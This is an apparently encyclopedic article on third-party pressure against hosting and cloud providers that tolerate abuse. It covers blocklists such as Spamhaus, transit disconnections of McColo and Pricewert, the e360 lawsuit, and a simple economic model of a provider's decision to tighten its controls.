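# Outside pressure on cloud and hosting providers that tolerate customer misuse

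## Who rents out computing power, and how outsiders can put pressure on them

A compute provider is a company that rents out servers, storage or AI chips. The term covers the web host that keeps a bakery's site online for a few dollars a month, large clouds such as Amazon Web Services, and data centres that lease capacity to other firms. Customers use the machines for many purposes, including training AI models (producing them from data) and running inference (using a finished model to answer requests). Some customers break the law or the provider's terms by sending spam, putting up copies of bank websites to collect passwords (phishing), or running servers that control malware on other people's computers.

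A provider's abuse controls are its checks on who its customers are and what they do, and its response to complaints. Industry bodies publish advice on running these controls, but *Security Reputation Metrics* (2023) points out that following the advice is voluntary and that hosts differ considerably in what they do. Third parties, meaning anyone other than the provider and its customer, have therefore tried since the 1990s to change how providers behave. They can apply pressure because every provider depends on other companies.

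### The suppliers behind one server

MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, openly rented out servers for abuse from 2011 until Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyzes its seized databases. Customers paid in advance. MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale and passed the rest to an outside merchant, whose existence it hid from the customer. The merchant then rented the server from an ordinary hosting company. MaxiDed and its merchants were in effect resellers, companies that rent capacity from one provider and rent it out to their own customers. MaxiDed held no internet addresses and ran no network, so all the infrastructure behind its sales belonged to other companies.

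The reseller can close the customer's account, but a reseller like MaxiDed makes its money by keeping such accounts open. The hosting company can switch the machine off. MaxiDed's upstream hosts switched off 15% to 23% of the abuse-friendly servers before the lease ran out, depending on the kind of abuse. This did MaxiDed little harm, because the customer had already paid and got no refund.

The data centre is the layer below the host. It supplies floor space, power and cooling, often to hosts that own their machines. It can evict a host, which takes all of that host's customers offline at once.

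Every server also needs an internet address. Regional registries allot addresses and register autonomous systems, which are networks that set their own routing policy. Each autonomous system is identified by a number, the ASN. A registry can refuse a request or take back what it allotted if the holder breaks its contract. Withholding an ASN puts little pressure on a host. According to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with counterparts in five other countries, a host can get a new ASN in two to five business days and move its addresses to it. Addresses are harder to get. Arnold's *Bulletproof Hosting* (2026), an article for the blocklist publisher Spamhaus, explains that every registry has a long waiting list for the older IPv4 addresses, which most hosting still needs. New hosts commonly lease addresses from brokers instead, and a broker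 can end the lease.

Hosts also depend on transit, the paid connection through which one network reaches the rest of the internet. If one transit network drops a host, the host must route its traffic another way. If all of them drop it, its machines keep running but almost nobody can reach them.

A payment firm can stop processing a hosting provider's payments, though this leaves the provider's servers running. The hosting provider MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods over its lifetime. PayPal became much harder for it to use in 2015, and it had stopped using PayPal by early 2018. By then it was taking a large part of its revenue in Bitcoin and had added eight other cryptocurrencies.

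The chip supplier is furthest from the customer. It can refuse a provider's next order and withhold support, but the chips it has already delivered will keep working. A refusal hardly affects a small web host, which can easily buy ordinary server processors second-hand. It matters more to a company that rents out the most advanced AI chips, because few firms make them.

Of these suppliers, Arnold considers the address brokers and the transit networks worth pressing, because a host cannot do without them and there are few of them. Noroozian and colleagues are more pessimistic about pressure on suppliers. MaxiDed's merchants drew on 394 upstream hosts, and although 15 of these supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers sold, hundreds of others could have replaced them. Pressing the 15 would probably have displaced the abuse to other providers instead of ending it. The two views conflict less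 than they seem to, because a criminal host with its own network has to find addresses and transit for itself, whereas one that resells other people's servers gets both included in the price.

Another difficulty is that the suppliers who could do the most damage to a host tend to know the least about its customers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes in *Bulletproof hosting providers* that upstream companies may not know whom they are ultimately serving. Their action is also the least selective, since a data centre or transit network that cuts off a host cuts off its lawful customers too.

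### Careless, tolerant and bulletproof providers

A careless provider runs a lawful business with poor checks, so abusers sign up along with everyone else. Low prices make this more likely. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) observes that very cheap servers, such as those of the host Contabo, attract both lawful and malicious users.

A knowingly tolerant provider also has a lawful business, but it keeps some customers it knows are abusive. Arnold describes intermediaries that serve many legitimate customers partly to hide a few rogue ones, and that offer the excuse "sorry, we had a really bad customer" when complaints become too loud.

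Bulletproof hosting is hosting sold on the promise that the seller will ignore or evade complaints and police requests. CISA defines a bulletproof host as a provider that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases" its infrastructure to cybercriminals. The Australian Cyber Security Centre dismisses the word "bulletproof" as marketing, since such hosts are as vulnerable to disruption as any others.

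How quickly a host responds to abuse reports gives outsiders a first clue to whether it tolerates misuse. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes a range from vigilant hosts that often remove malicious content within hours, through slower and more selective ones, to bulletproof hosts that seem to ignore every notice. But a slow host may be understaffed rather than unwilling to act. Arnold's test is how a company responds after one of its addresses is put on a blocklist. A legitimate company quickly explains the cause and says what it has changed. A rogue one delays, issues an oddly narrow denial, or replies only after the bad customer has left on its own. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and a careless company could fail it too. The distinction still matters because a careless provider may act once it is informed, while a tolerant one also needs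 a reason to act.

### Why a provider may put up with abuse

Abuse controls cost a provider money because it must pay staff to read complaints and loses some honest customers who dislike handing over documents. Most of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as people who might otherwise have money stolen from their bank accounts and hospitals that might otherwise have their files encrypted by attackers. When controls are weak, these outsiders bear the cost, which economists call an externality. *Economics of Malware*, a 2008 OECD working paper, found significant externalities in the security decisions of legitimate internet businesses, but also some market incentives that counteract them.

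Victims can lose far more than a hosting provider earns. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports a US indictment alleging that victims lost $62m in criminal activity linked to three people behind one bulletproof service. MaxiDed, a different company, had revenue of $3.4m over seven years. Because the companies differ and the losses are only alleged, the comparison is good for an order of magnitude at most.

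An ordinary host can also end up tolerating misuse without being greedy. Shared hosting, where many customers' sites sit on one machine, is a competitive business with low margins, and security is easy to cut back on. Abusive customers don't pay the host more than others do. At MaxiDed, the median monthly price of a dedicated machine was $95 without permission to abuse it and $146 with permission, and the median for a virtual server (a share of a machine that behaves like a whole one) rose from $25 to $35. MaxiDed and its merchants kept the difference, and the upstream hosting company made an ordinary sale.

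### A model of the provider's choice

The following model is this reference's own, and its figures are illustrative. Let *L* be a provider's yearly revenue from lawful customers and *p* the share of it that the provider would lose if other networks blocked it. Let *A* be its revenue from abusers, which it gives up if it tightens its controls, and *C* the yearly cost of those controls. The provider tightens when

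*p* × *L* > *A* + *C*

that is, when the lawful revenue it would otherwise lose exceeds what it earns from abusers plus what the controls cost.

| | Ordinary host | Bulletproof host | Very large cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful revenue (*L*) | $10m | $0.1m | $10bn |
| Share that blocking would remove (*p*) | 10% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Lawful revenue at risk (*p* × *L*) | $1m | $0.1m | $10m |
| Revenue from abusers (*A*) | $0.2m | $3m | $200m |
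| Cost of controls (*C*) | $0.3m | any | $300m |
| Does blocking make it tighten? | Yes | No | No |

The ordinary host stands to lose $1m and can avoid the loss for $0.5m, so it tightens. It would do so for any *p* above 5%. The bulletproof host would lose only $0.1m even if a block removed all of its honest revenue, far less than the $3m it earns from abusers. The cloud in the last column is a thousand times the size of the ordinary host and has the same 5% break-even point, but its *p* is lower because few networks are willing to block it.

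Why not? A blocker has a calculation of its own. It blocks only when the harm it avoids exceeds the value of the lawful traffic it loses, a loss that falls partly on innocent users who share addresses, networks or suppliers with the target (collateral damage). Serjantov and Clayton, in *Modelling Incentives for Email Blocking Strategies*, worked out an early version of this for email in 2005. In their model network A should go on accepting mail from network B as long as

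*U*(*B*) ≥ *n* × *V*(*B*)

where *U*(*B*) is the value to A of being able to write to B's users, *n* is the number of A's own users, and *V*(*B*) is the cost of the spam that B sends to one address. A network with many users is worth writing to, and this protects it even when it sends a good deal of spam.

Researchers tested blocking rules on two weeks of incoming mail at Demon Internet, a large British internet provider. Blocking the 100 autonomous systems that sent the most spam would have removed about three-quarters of all spam, but also about half a million genuine messages a day. Blocking 14 small systems that sent almost nothing but spam would have been much more selective, stopping 21,945 spam messages and 165 genuine ones over the two weeks. The data are old and come from one company, but current advice reflects the same trade-off. CISA warns that blocking a whole autonomous system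 may cut off legitimate traffic, and Intel 471 tells its readers not to block entire hosting providers merely by association. Criminal hosts can exploit this restraint by renting from companies with many honest customers. Intel 471 traced one bulletproof service to machines at 19 hosting providers.

There is some evidence that the model's first column describes real behaviour. Spamhaus' *Enable badness and the stats will speak for themselves* (2019) describes a hosting company that for years did not properly enforce its own rules, and whose largest customer was at one point a known spammer. Other networks blocked its whole AS. Customers left, support costs rose and new business became hard to find. The company then began to enforce its rules and set up an abuse team. But police had also seized some of its customers' servers, so blocking was not the only pressure. Spamhaus does not name the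 company or give figures, and it has an interest in the story's moral. The same goes for Arnold's claim that even the most stubborn suppliers of bulletproof hosts eventually give in.

The model also assumes that a provider that cleans up will get its traffic back. Serjantov and Clayton heard at Demon that some sites took a long time to lift a block after the company had fixed the problem. A provider that expects this has less reason to tighten its controls. A large cloud that blocking cannot hurt may still have strict controls for other reasons, such as legal risk or customers who pay with stolen cards.

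Outsiders may be able to put pressure on a bulletproof host by raising its costs. MaxiDed made only about $280,000 over the seven years, before paying its staff, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. Noroozian and colleagues infer that even a small rise in operating costs might put such a host out of business. That seems right for MaxiDed on its own, but its operators also used it to get free servers for their file-sharing site, which earned more than $4m over roughly the same period. Owners in that position might well keep running the host at a loss.

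### The levers

Outsiders have tried seven levers, and each works on a different part of the calculation.

- Blocking means that other networks refuse a provider's mail or traffic, often by consulting a blocklist, and so put its lawful revenue at risk.
- Disconnection goes further: transit networks stop carrying the provider's traffic, which threatens all its revenue, lawful or not.
- Publicity, such as a published ranking of the most abused hosts, can drive away customers and suppliers who care about their names.
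- Lawsuits let victims seek damages or a court order, and so raise the price of keeping an abuser.
- Sanctions freeze a provider's assets and bar others from dealing with it; the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* announced one such case, that of the Russian host Media Land, in November 2025.
- Identity rules, or know-your-customer (KYC) duties, oblige a provider to establish and verify who its customers are, whether or not the checks pay for themselves.
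- Control of chip supply makes future deliveries depend on the provider's conduct, and so threatens revenue that it has yet to earn.

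## From 1997: blocklists that penalise hosts as well as senders

Blocking is the oldest of these forms of pressure. In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of internet addresses that had sent them spam. Word spread, as Levine recounts in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010), and they started distributing the list to other networks. It became known as the Real-time Blackhole List (RBL) of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). The RBL was the model for later blocklists, which are published lists of addresses or networks that others use to refuse mail or traffic.

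Subscribers first took the RBL as a feed for their routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. The feed used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell one another which addresses they can reach. A router with the feed discarded every packet addressed to a listed machine. According to PCH's *maps rbl bgp cisco config faq*, a spammer's opening packet still arrived, but the reply did not get back, so the two machines could not connect. This blocked web traffic and all other traffic with the listed machine, as well as spam.

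Vixie (2008) writes in *History Question* that his colleague Eric Ziegast disliked refusing all of a network's traffic when refusing its mail would do. So in October 1997 Ziegast turned the list into entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to look up names, and wrote four lines of mail-server rules to consult it. Mail administrators found this much easier to adopt, and imitators followed. Steve Linford founded Spamhaus, now the most prominent blocklist publisher, in 1998. By 2012 Lewis and Sergeant, in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, put the number of public lists at more than 700.

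### One lookup

Levine describes what happens when a mail server receives a connection from the address 192.0.2.99 and consults a blocklist published under the domain bad.example.com.

1. The server reverses the four numbers of the address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It adds the list's domain and asks the DNS for the entry 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. If there is no such entry, the address is not on the list. The server tries the next list or accepts the connection.
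4. If the answer is 127.0.0.2, or another number beginning with 127, the address is on the list. The answer is only a code and does not lead to a real machine. Some publishers use different final numbers for different kinds of abuse.
5. The server then usually refuses the connection, and it can pass the publisher's stated reason back to the sender in the error message. Some servers instead add the listing to a score and weigh it with other signs of spam.

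A listing does harm only to the extent that other people's mail servers consult the list, because the publisher itself blocks nothing. Tens of thousands of sites use the popular lists, according to Lewis and Sergeant, and some of these sites are very large. In July 2018 the email consultancy Word to the Wise published an error message showing that Microsoft had refused an email because of a Spamhaus listing. A host whose customers cannot write to anyone with a Microsoft mailbox will soon receive complaints from them.

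### How a listing puts pressure on the host

A spammer whose address is blocklisted can rent another. Lewis and Sergeant report that the first DNS blocklist had a major impact on spammers at fixed addresses, who then began relaying their mail through other people's unsecured servers. A hosting company cannot move so easily, and it can close the spammer's account, so blocklist publishers have targeted hosts as well.

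Spamhaus uses the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) for this, which holds 30,000 to 40,000 listings on average. A web host can be listed without sending any messages, because the criteria cover much more than sending spam. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* also lists phishing sites, servers that control malware, and bulletproof hosting, which includes "tacit actions not to disconnect customers" who spam or commit cybercrime.

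Spamhaus starts with evidence about a particular address and may first publish an informational listing, which warns the network but blocks nothing. According to Levine (2021), in *IP reputation lookup (prefix not single IP)*, a full listing begins with one address, and Spamhaus may widen it to a range of 256 or more when it sees a pattern of abuse. Spamhaus emails the network or hosting company responsible, and only that company can ask for removal.

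Under this rule, a customer whose mail bounces has to convince the host that it has fixed the problem, and the host has to explain the fix to Spamhaus, which doesn't charge for removal. In Spamhaus's example of a spammer with a dedicated server, the host takes the machine offline, clears its DNS entries and stops accepting the customer's mail.

If the host does nothing, Spamhaus may make an escalation listing, which covers the host's wider address space, or its suppliers, because it has not dealt with an abusive customer. Spamhaus gives these signals for it:

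- the network ignores listings and notices for a significant period;
- it claims to have removed a spammer who keeps reappearing;
- it provides bulletproof hosting, or connects networks that do;
- it shows some other pattern of persistent spam or security trouble.

Matthew Stith, who represents Spamhaus to the industry, gave network operators a shorter version in October 2024. *Policy in Action* (Stith, 2024) lists failure to resolve a problem, dishonesty about resolving it, silence, and refusal to act. Stith calls escalation a "last resort" and says there are "very few" escalations, but his slides give no number.

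An escalated listing can cover the host's own infrastructure (such as the mail servers its staff use), a wider range of its addresses, or its entire network. Each wider listing raises *p*, the share of lawful revenue at risk in the model above, because it affects customers who have done nothing wrong. The last targets are address brokers and transit networks. Arnold says that Spamhaus puts their networks on the SBL if they serve bulletproof hosts, particularly if they do so repeatedly or ignore reports.

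Spamhaus's current policy openly allows it to list an entire network anywhere, but it described its policy differently in 2003. That year the network operator Hank Nussbacher complained that someone had warned him to drop a customer, which served African internet cafés, or have his company's own mail servers blocked. According to the warning, blocking would widen from the single address to the surrounding range, then to the whole provider and finally to the provider's supplier. Linford (2003), in *williams spamhaus blacklist*, answered that this was the practice of SPEWS, a rival list, and that Spamhaus did not "block whole ISPs". He then admitted that Spamhaus was, as an exception, blocking large parts of Chinanet Shanghai, where it had 120 listings, all for spammers based in the United States.

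### Refusing all traffic

A mail blocklist has little effect on a customer who doesn't need to send mail. On a mailing list for network operators in August 2026, Suresh Ramasubramanian observed that abusers use blocklisted addresses for other purposes, such as directing attacks, opening fake accounts or hosting illegal content. Jeroen (2026), another participant, replied that this was why the DROP list exists.

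DROP stands for Don't Route Or Peer. Networks load the list into their routers or firewalls to block all traffic, including web traffic, to and from the addresses on it. The security vendor Egressif describes it as a subset of the SBL that holds the worst address ranges and autonomous systems. In June 2012 Spamhaus (2012) began to offer it as a BGP feed, the way Rand and Vixie first distributed the RBL.

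Jeroen calls DROP "a very rough hammer". He thinks a network has to be really bad to get onto it, since Spamhaus seldom changes the entries. Even so, he recommends having staff check each new entry before applying it. A DROP listing harms a host much more than a mail listing does. A customer who runs an online shop might put up with bounced mail for a week, but will not stay with a host whose servers shoppers cannot reach.

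Stith describes Stellar Group, a French company that, according to Spamhaus, ran the network behind a bulletproof host. The host advertised remotely controlled computers that customers could rent anonymously, and the host's autonomous system was registered to a front man in Belgium. Spamhaus listed its addresses and put pressure on the upstream networks, and a mistake by the operators then revealed the company behind them. Stellar Group responded by getting its own autonomous system and using 256 addresses leased through a Bulgarian broker. Spamhaus put those on DROP too, because of who controlled them. The pressure made the operation move and exposed it, but Stith does not claim that it closed.

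### Evidence that hosts respond

The most detailed account of a company changing its controls under this pressure comes from IPXO, a firm that leases out internet addresses. In *Spam Wars*, its engineering manager, Anfalovas, says that as leasing grew, SBL listings increased faster than the company could resolve them, and its reputation suffered. IPXO made three changes in 2023.

In April IPXO restricted reverse DNS, the records that attach a name to an address. Some customers had been giving their addresses obviously false names, such as Microsoft's, and changing them every week. IPXO began to scan the records automatically and switched off customers' control over them by default. Listings and spam reports both fell, but spam reports then rose above their earlier level as abusers came back under other company names.

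In May IPXO tightened its identity checks. It accepted only companies with a working website and email address, sometimes asked for legal documents, and checked sanctions lists and the reputation of the applicant's domains. Its approval rate fell from 50% to 25%, and it banned more than 10% of its customers. Customers reversed more of their card payments, and attackers flooded the company's systems with traffic for about two weeks.

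By then most of the spam involved addresses that nobody was leasing. Abusers were announcing IPXO's idle addresses to the internet as their own, which is known as route hijacking. In September IPXO began using cryptographic records of which network may announce an address, and it introduced fees for handling abuse cases. Anfalovas reports that listings and spam cases were lower at the end than at the start, and advises others to "be prepared to lose some customers and revenue".

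IPXO's experience fits the model well. The company tightened its controls when listings threatened its main business, and it lost customers and had to pay for the controls. Its experience also shows that much of the first success was abuse moving elsewhere, some of it within the same company. But Anfalovas was speaking for a firm that wants buyers to think its addresses are clean, and no outsider checked the figures.

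A second example is the host that set up an abuse team after Spamhaus blocked its whole network, though the account is Spamhaus's own, and Spamhaus sells blocklist data. Several other security firms had also blocked the network, so it is hard to say how much of the effect was due to Spamhaus.

*Spamhaus Shows What's Next For Block Listing* (Piscitello, 2013) gives a third example. Piscitello, then head of security at ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, belonged to neither camp, although he approved of what Spamhaus did. In October 2013, he reports, Spamhaus listed a block of about a million addresses belonging to Chinanet's Guangdong network, part of China Telecom. The network's operator quickly noticed and worked with Spamhaus to clear the listing, which suggests that escalation can get the attention of even a very large provider. Piscitello does not say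 whether abuse from the network fell afterwards. Ten years earlier, Linford had expected his Shanghai escalation to resolve itself "any moment now", because the network there was starting to remove its spammers. Guangdong is a different network, so the 2013 listing was not simply a relapse, but the pressure on Shanghai had evidently not been enough to change Guangdong.

Abusers' own behaviour is also some evidence that listings hurt. Arnold says that Spamhaus has seen criminals warn each other away from suppliers that had been through an escalation. He also lists ways around escalation. Some suppliers keep the bulletproof host as a customer through a decoy internet company, which hides their main brand. Some hosts hide which data centre they use by routing traffic through a remote service that filters attacks. People would hardly take this trouble if listings did not hurt, but these workarounds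 also let a supplier appear to give in while keeping the customer.

These accounts all describe cases that someone chose to report, and none compares the listed hosts with similar unlisted ones. Researchers later measured how publishing abuse rankings affects hosts, but publishing rankings is a milder form of pressure than refusing hosts' mail.

### Objections

Many hosts dislike Spamhaus intensely. *Judge, Jury, and Wannabe Executioner*, an article on the hosting-trade site LowEndBox, collects their complaints and accuses Spamhaus of being quick to block and slow to correct mistakes. One small host, Mynymbox, says Spamhaus kept its customers' ordinary domains on a related list of domain names because of a "bad Internet neighbourhood". The host says it had long since removed the phishing domains responsible, and that Spamhaus usually closed the ticket without comment when it questioned the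 decision.

Only Spamhaus can remove a listing, so nobody outside it can overrule such a decision. Defenders of blocklists usually reply that a blocklist is an opinion, and that responsibility rests with whoever acts on it. Lewis and Sergeant take this view, but they ask publishers to state their criteria, keep a record of each listing, answer removal requests within seven days and let listings expire. For automated lists, they favour removal on request with no questions asked, because the system will soon relist an address that keeps sending spam.

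The reply holds for the mail server's owner, who can switch to another list, but not for the host. The host cannot choose which list Microsoft uses, and a small host has nothing to bargain with. An operator quoted by LowEndBox says there is nothing on such networks "that enough people need to cause an actual scene". He adds that hosts that advertise privacy attract abusers as well as people with good reasons to want it, so they cannot expect to stay in good standing with Spamhaus.

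Blocklist errors are certain to occur. Lewis and Sergeant mention corrupted data, old listings restored by accident and badly misfiring detection. To make administrators stop consulting a list they were closing, some publishers have listed every address on the internet, so that any mail server still using the list refused all its mail. Individual mistakes are harder to settle, because almost everyone on a list claims to be there by mistake. Levine (2025) says listed parties are sometimes confused and often lie, and that a real mistake is not easy to recognise "in the noise".

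In *Spamhaus flags any IP announced by our ASN as a criminal network*, Zhi (2023) complained that Spamhaus had listed every range his small network announced, including ranges it had not begun to use, and asked whether this was deliberate or a misjudgement. It may not have been a technical fault, since Spamhaus lists addresses in advance when it believes it knows who controls them. But if Spamhaus wrongly judges a network to be criminal, the operator cannot cite addresses it has not yet used as evidence of good conduct.

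Listing a whole address range also affects innocent customers whose addresses fall within it. Piscitello compares the practice to a neighbourhood boycott. A network that applies a blocklist blocks access only for its own users, whereas a court that seizes a domain blocks access for everyone. He expects lawful customers to leave badly run providers, and the providers to clean up to keep them. On this account, escalation works partly by harming these customers, who would otherwise have no reason to complain or leave.

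That is easier to defend if the neighbours can move cheaply and know why their mail is bouncing, but often they don't know. Arnold reports that some address brokers lease ranges already on the SBL to lawful customers who don't know about the listing, apparently to force Spamhaus to remove it. Spamhaus must then choose between harming those customers by keeping the listing and rewarding the broker by removing it.

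Blocklist publishers' authority over hosts is open to question. Spamhaus says that it is not a law enforcement agency, but that courts and police are often too slow, so it lists according to published policies that its users accept. It also holds that any network wishing to exchange mail with those users "MUST enforce policies prohibiting abuse", and that the rules must cover the network's customers' customers. A host that never agreed to Spamhaus's policies therefore has to follow them or lose access to those users' mailboxes.

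Conflicts of interest make this worse. Around the turn of the century, the transit network AboveNet blocked ORBS, which listed insecure mail servers and competed with MAPS. Two AboveNet executives were also owners of MAPS. Vixie says AboveNet was only enforcing its rules, because ORBS scanned other people's servers without permission, and that the block would have shocked nobody if AboveNet had had no connection to MAPS. He may be right about the rules, but outsiders had no independent body to ask. Jeroen would like several trusted lists, including some run by operators' groups, so that networks could combine them into their own rankings. This would reduce the power of any one publisher, but hosts would have to satisfy several.

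### UCEPROTECT Level 3

The blocklist UCEPROTECT uses an extreme and disputed form of escalation. Its Level 3 list covers every address in an autonomous system once abuse from that network passes a threshold. A company that has never sent spam can be listed because of abuse by other customers of its host. Listings expire without charge if the abuse subsides, but the publisher charges for earlier removal.

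The guidelines of Lewis and Sergeant allow listings this broad, even if they catch innocent mail, provided that the publisher discloses how aggressive the list is and administrators can decide for themselves. Without naming UCEPROTECT, they say that publishers must not charge for removal or for "faster handling", because this comes close to extortion or a protection racket, and even an unjustified accusation of this damages blocklists in general. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) opens with their advice to avoid lists that charge.

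UCEPROTECT's listings expire, so nobody has to pay for removal. But a publisher that sells early removal earns more when it lists more innocent addresses. The fee also weakens the pressure on the host, which can pay for removal and keep the abusive customer.

### How targets fought back

According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, MAPS published a page called "How to Sue Us" in the hope of creating favourable case law, and at least three companies sued it in 2000, including the web host Media3.

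The best-known case is e360 v. Spamhaus. e360 Insight, an Illinois marketing firm run by David Linhardt, sent email on behalf of other businesses. Spamhaus listed it as a spammer, and in 2006 e360 sued for defamation and for interference with its existing and prospective contracts. *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (Hamilton, 2011), the opinion in the final appeal, describes what followed. Spamhaus, then a British non-profit company, objected that the American court had no jurisdiction over it, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. The court entered a default judgment, meaning that e360 won because Spamhaus did not contest the case, and awarded $11,715,000 based on Linhardt's sworn statement. Of this, $9.25m was for lost work with prospective customers, according to a later opinion of the trial court, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*. An injunction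 also barred Spamhaus from listing e360 or Linhardt as a source of spam.

Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. In 2007 the appeal court let the default judgment stand but set aside the damages and the injunction, because Linhardt's statement alone was not enough to prove the loss (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007). e360 now only had to give a reasonable estimate of the harm.

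It failed to do this. Linhardt repeatedly missed his deposition. e360 named 16 new witnesses long after it should have, and raised its claim to $135m. The trial judge excluded the witnesses and did not believe Linhardt's figures, which had come down to $30m by closing argument. He accepted only that e360 had lost three customers who together paid about $27,000 a month. He awarded one month's payments, plus a dollar for each of the two other claims, for a total of $27,002. On the second appeal, Hamilton and two colleagues threw out the $27,000 because it was revenue and e360 had not shown how much of it would have been profit. That left $3, one dollar for each claim. One of the colleagues, Richard Posner, had told e360's lawyer at the hearing that his presentation of the damages was "not only incompetent, it's grotesque", the ABA Journal reported in *7th Circuit Judge Blisters Lawyer for 'Grotesque'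 Damages Argument*.

Spamhaus (2011) called the result a victory, which it was financially, but the case is a weak precedent because Spamhaus had lost on liability by default. No court decided whether it was right to list e360 or whether such a listing is lawful. Hamilton did observe that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email", but only to explain why its staff would not know how many messages had failed to arrive.

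Others attacked Spamhaus directly. In March 2013, after it had listed the Dutch host CyberBunker, attackers flooded Spamhaus with junk traffic from many machines at once. It was one of the largest attacks of its kind up to then. Spamhaus turned for protection to Cloudflare, a company that filters such traffic, and the attackers then targeted Cloudflare and the networks that carried its traffic. Spamhaus and Cloudflare would later quarrel over abusive customers. In April Spanish police arrested a Dutch man linked to CyberBunker. Blocklists had been attacked before, and Lewis and Sergeant had advised their publishers a year earlier to plan for it. Spamhaus now answers lookups from more than 80 public servers around the world, so an attacker would have to overwhelm far more than one website to take the list offline.

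## 2008–2010: networks disconnect hosts that serve criminals

Transit suppliers can go further than blocklists by disconnecting a host. Between 2007 and 2010 they disconnected several that served criminals, in one case under a court order.

### How a disconnection works

A host uses BGP to announce its addresses to its transit supplier. The supplier passes the announcement on to other networks, which pass it on in turn, until routers around the world have a path to the host. To disconnect the host, the supplier ends the contract and stops passing on the announcement, and the other networks drop the path. Routers elsewhere then discard packets meant for the host, unless it has a second supplier.

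A disconnected host keeps its data, its addresses and its network number (in 2025–2026, some hosts lost their network numbers too). If another supplier agrees to announce the same addresses, everything on them comes back online.

These disconnections mattered mostly because of botnets. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malware and controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. The infected machines take instructions from a command-and-control server, or controller, and many of them send spam. When the controller's host loses its transit, the instructions stop, but the machines stay infected.

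Disconnection also changes the provider's calculation in the model above, because it takes the revenue from abusers, *A*, as well as the lawful revenue, *L*. Let *q* be the chance that a host which carries on as before is cut off for good. Carrying on is then worth (1 − *q*) × (*L* + *A*) on average, tightening is worth *L* − *C*, and the host tightens when

*q* × (*L* + *A*) > *A* + *C*

With the illustrative figures used earlier, the ordinary host tightens its controls once *q* passes about 5%. The bulletproof host would need to be about 97% sure of permanent disconnection before tightening, even if controls cost it nothing, so it does better to carry on and look for its next supplier.

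### From the Russian Business Network to McColo

The Russian Business Network, a host notorious for its criminal customers, dispersed to other networks in 2007. In September 2008 Atrivo, an American host also known as Intercage, lost its internet connections. Its suppliers cut them off after learning how much criminal activity Atrivo hosted, according to Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher whose evidence appears in the FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2009).

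Networks also disconnected McColo, a Californian host, on Tuesday 11 November 2008. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) lists child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and botnet controllers among the things its customers kept there. Complaints had achieved little. Hackaday's *Company shutdown causes 2/3rds drop in all spam* (2008) reports that McColo often responded by moving the servers to new addresses, and Spamhaus had been warning about the company for several years. McColo's two suppliers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. By June 2009 the FTC was calling McColo defunct.

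Clayton, who had co-written the 2005 model of email blocking, studied the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. His data run from 6 October to 24 November, covering five weeks before the disconnection and not quite two weeks after it. Spam dropped sharply, while genuine mail stayed fairly steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so a loss of customers does not explain the drop. The large day-to-day swings in spam, which Clayton took as a sign of a few major senders, also disappeared. He gives no percentage of his own for the total fall, but cites reports that spam dropped to as little as a third of its previous volume.

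He wanted to know whether the lost spam had been easy to block anyway. The provider first rejected some mail using checks that needed little computing power, then passed the rest to a content filter that needed more. Before the disconnection, the initial checks caught between 32% and 56% of spam, depending on the day, and afterwards about 43%. Some individual checks changed much more. The check for nonexistent recipient addresses had stopped up to 900,000 messages a day, but afterwards stopped about 50,000. Rejections based on blocklists fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. Much of what McColo's botnets sent had therefore never reached an inbox, and a mail provider that already blocked it gained less from the disconnection than the headlines suggested.

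Clayton's data stop too early to show the recovery. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) says that spam began rising again after two weeks. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), based on the mail filtering it sold to businesses, found that the weekly average for spam had returned to its old level in the second half of March, four months after the disconnection.

### FTC v. Pricewert

Pricewert LLC, which traded as 3FN, was registered in Oregon, gave an address in Belize and kept many of its servers in San Jose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that criminals overseas controlled it. Its memorandum to the court drew on several investigators:

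- A NASA agent tracing break-ins at the agency had copied several McColo servers under a search warrant. One held chat logs in which 3FN's head of programming agreed to work with a customer who controlled 200,000 infected computers.
- Spamhaus had sent 3FN more than 70 abuse reports since 2005. 3FN would take a server down, wait for Spamhaus to lift the listing and then put it back.
- The Shadowserver Foundation, a group of security researchers, found 4,576 malicious programs that used 3FN's servers as controllers. At least five controllers that 3FN claimed to have removed were still running.
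- The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had confirmed apparent child pornography at 3FN in more than 500 cases.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the FTC's request on 2 June 2009, without notifying Pricewert. Its *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required transit suppliers to disconnect Pricewert, suspend its addresses and not reassign them. Data centres had to unplug the servers and lock Pricewert's staff out, which made it much harder for Pricewert to come back through a new supplier. The order also bound any supplier that knew of it and went on serving Pricewert. Three data centres in San Jose complied, and 3FN stayed down. In May 2010 the FTC announced that the closure was permanent and that a receiver would sell the servers.

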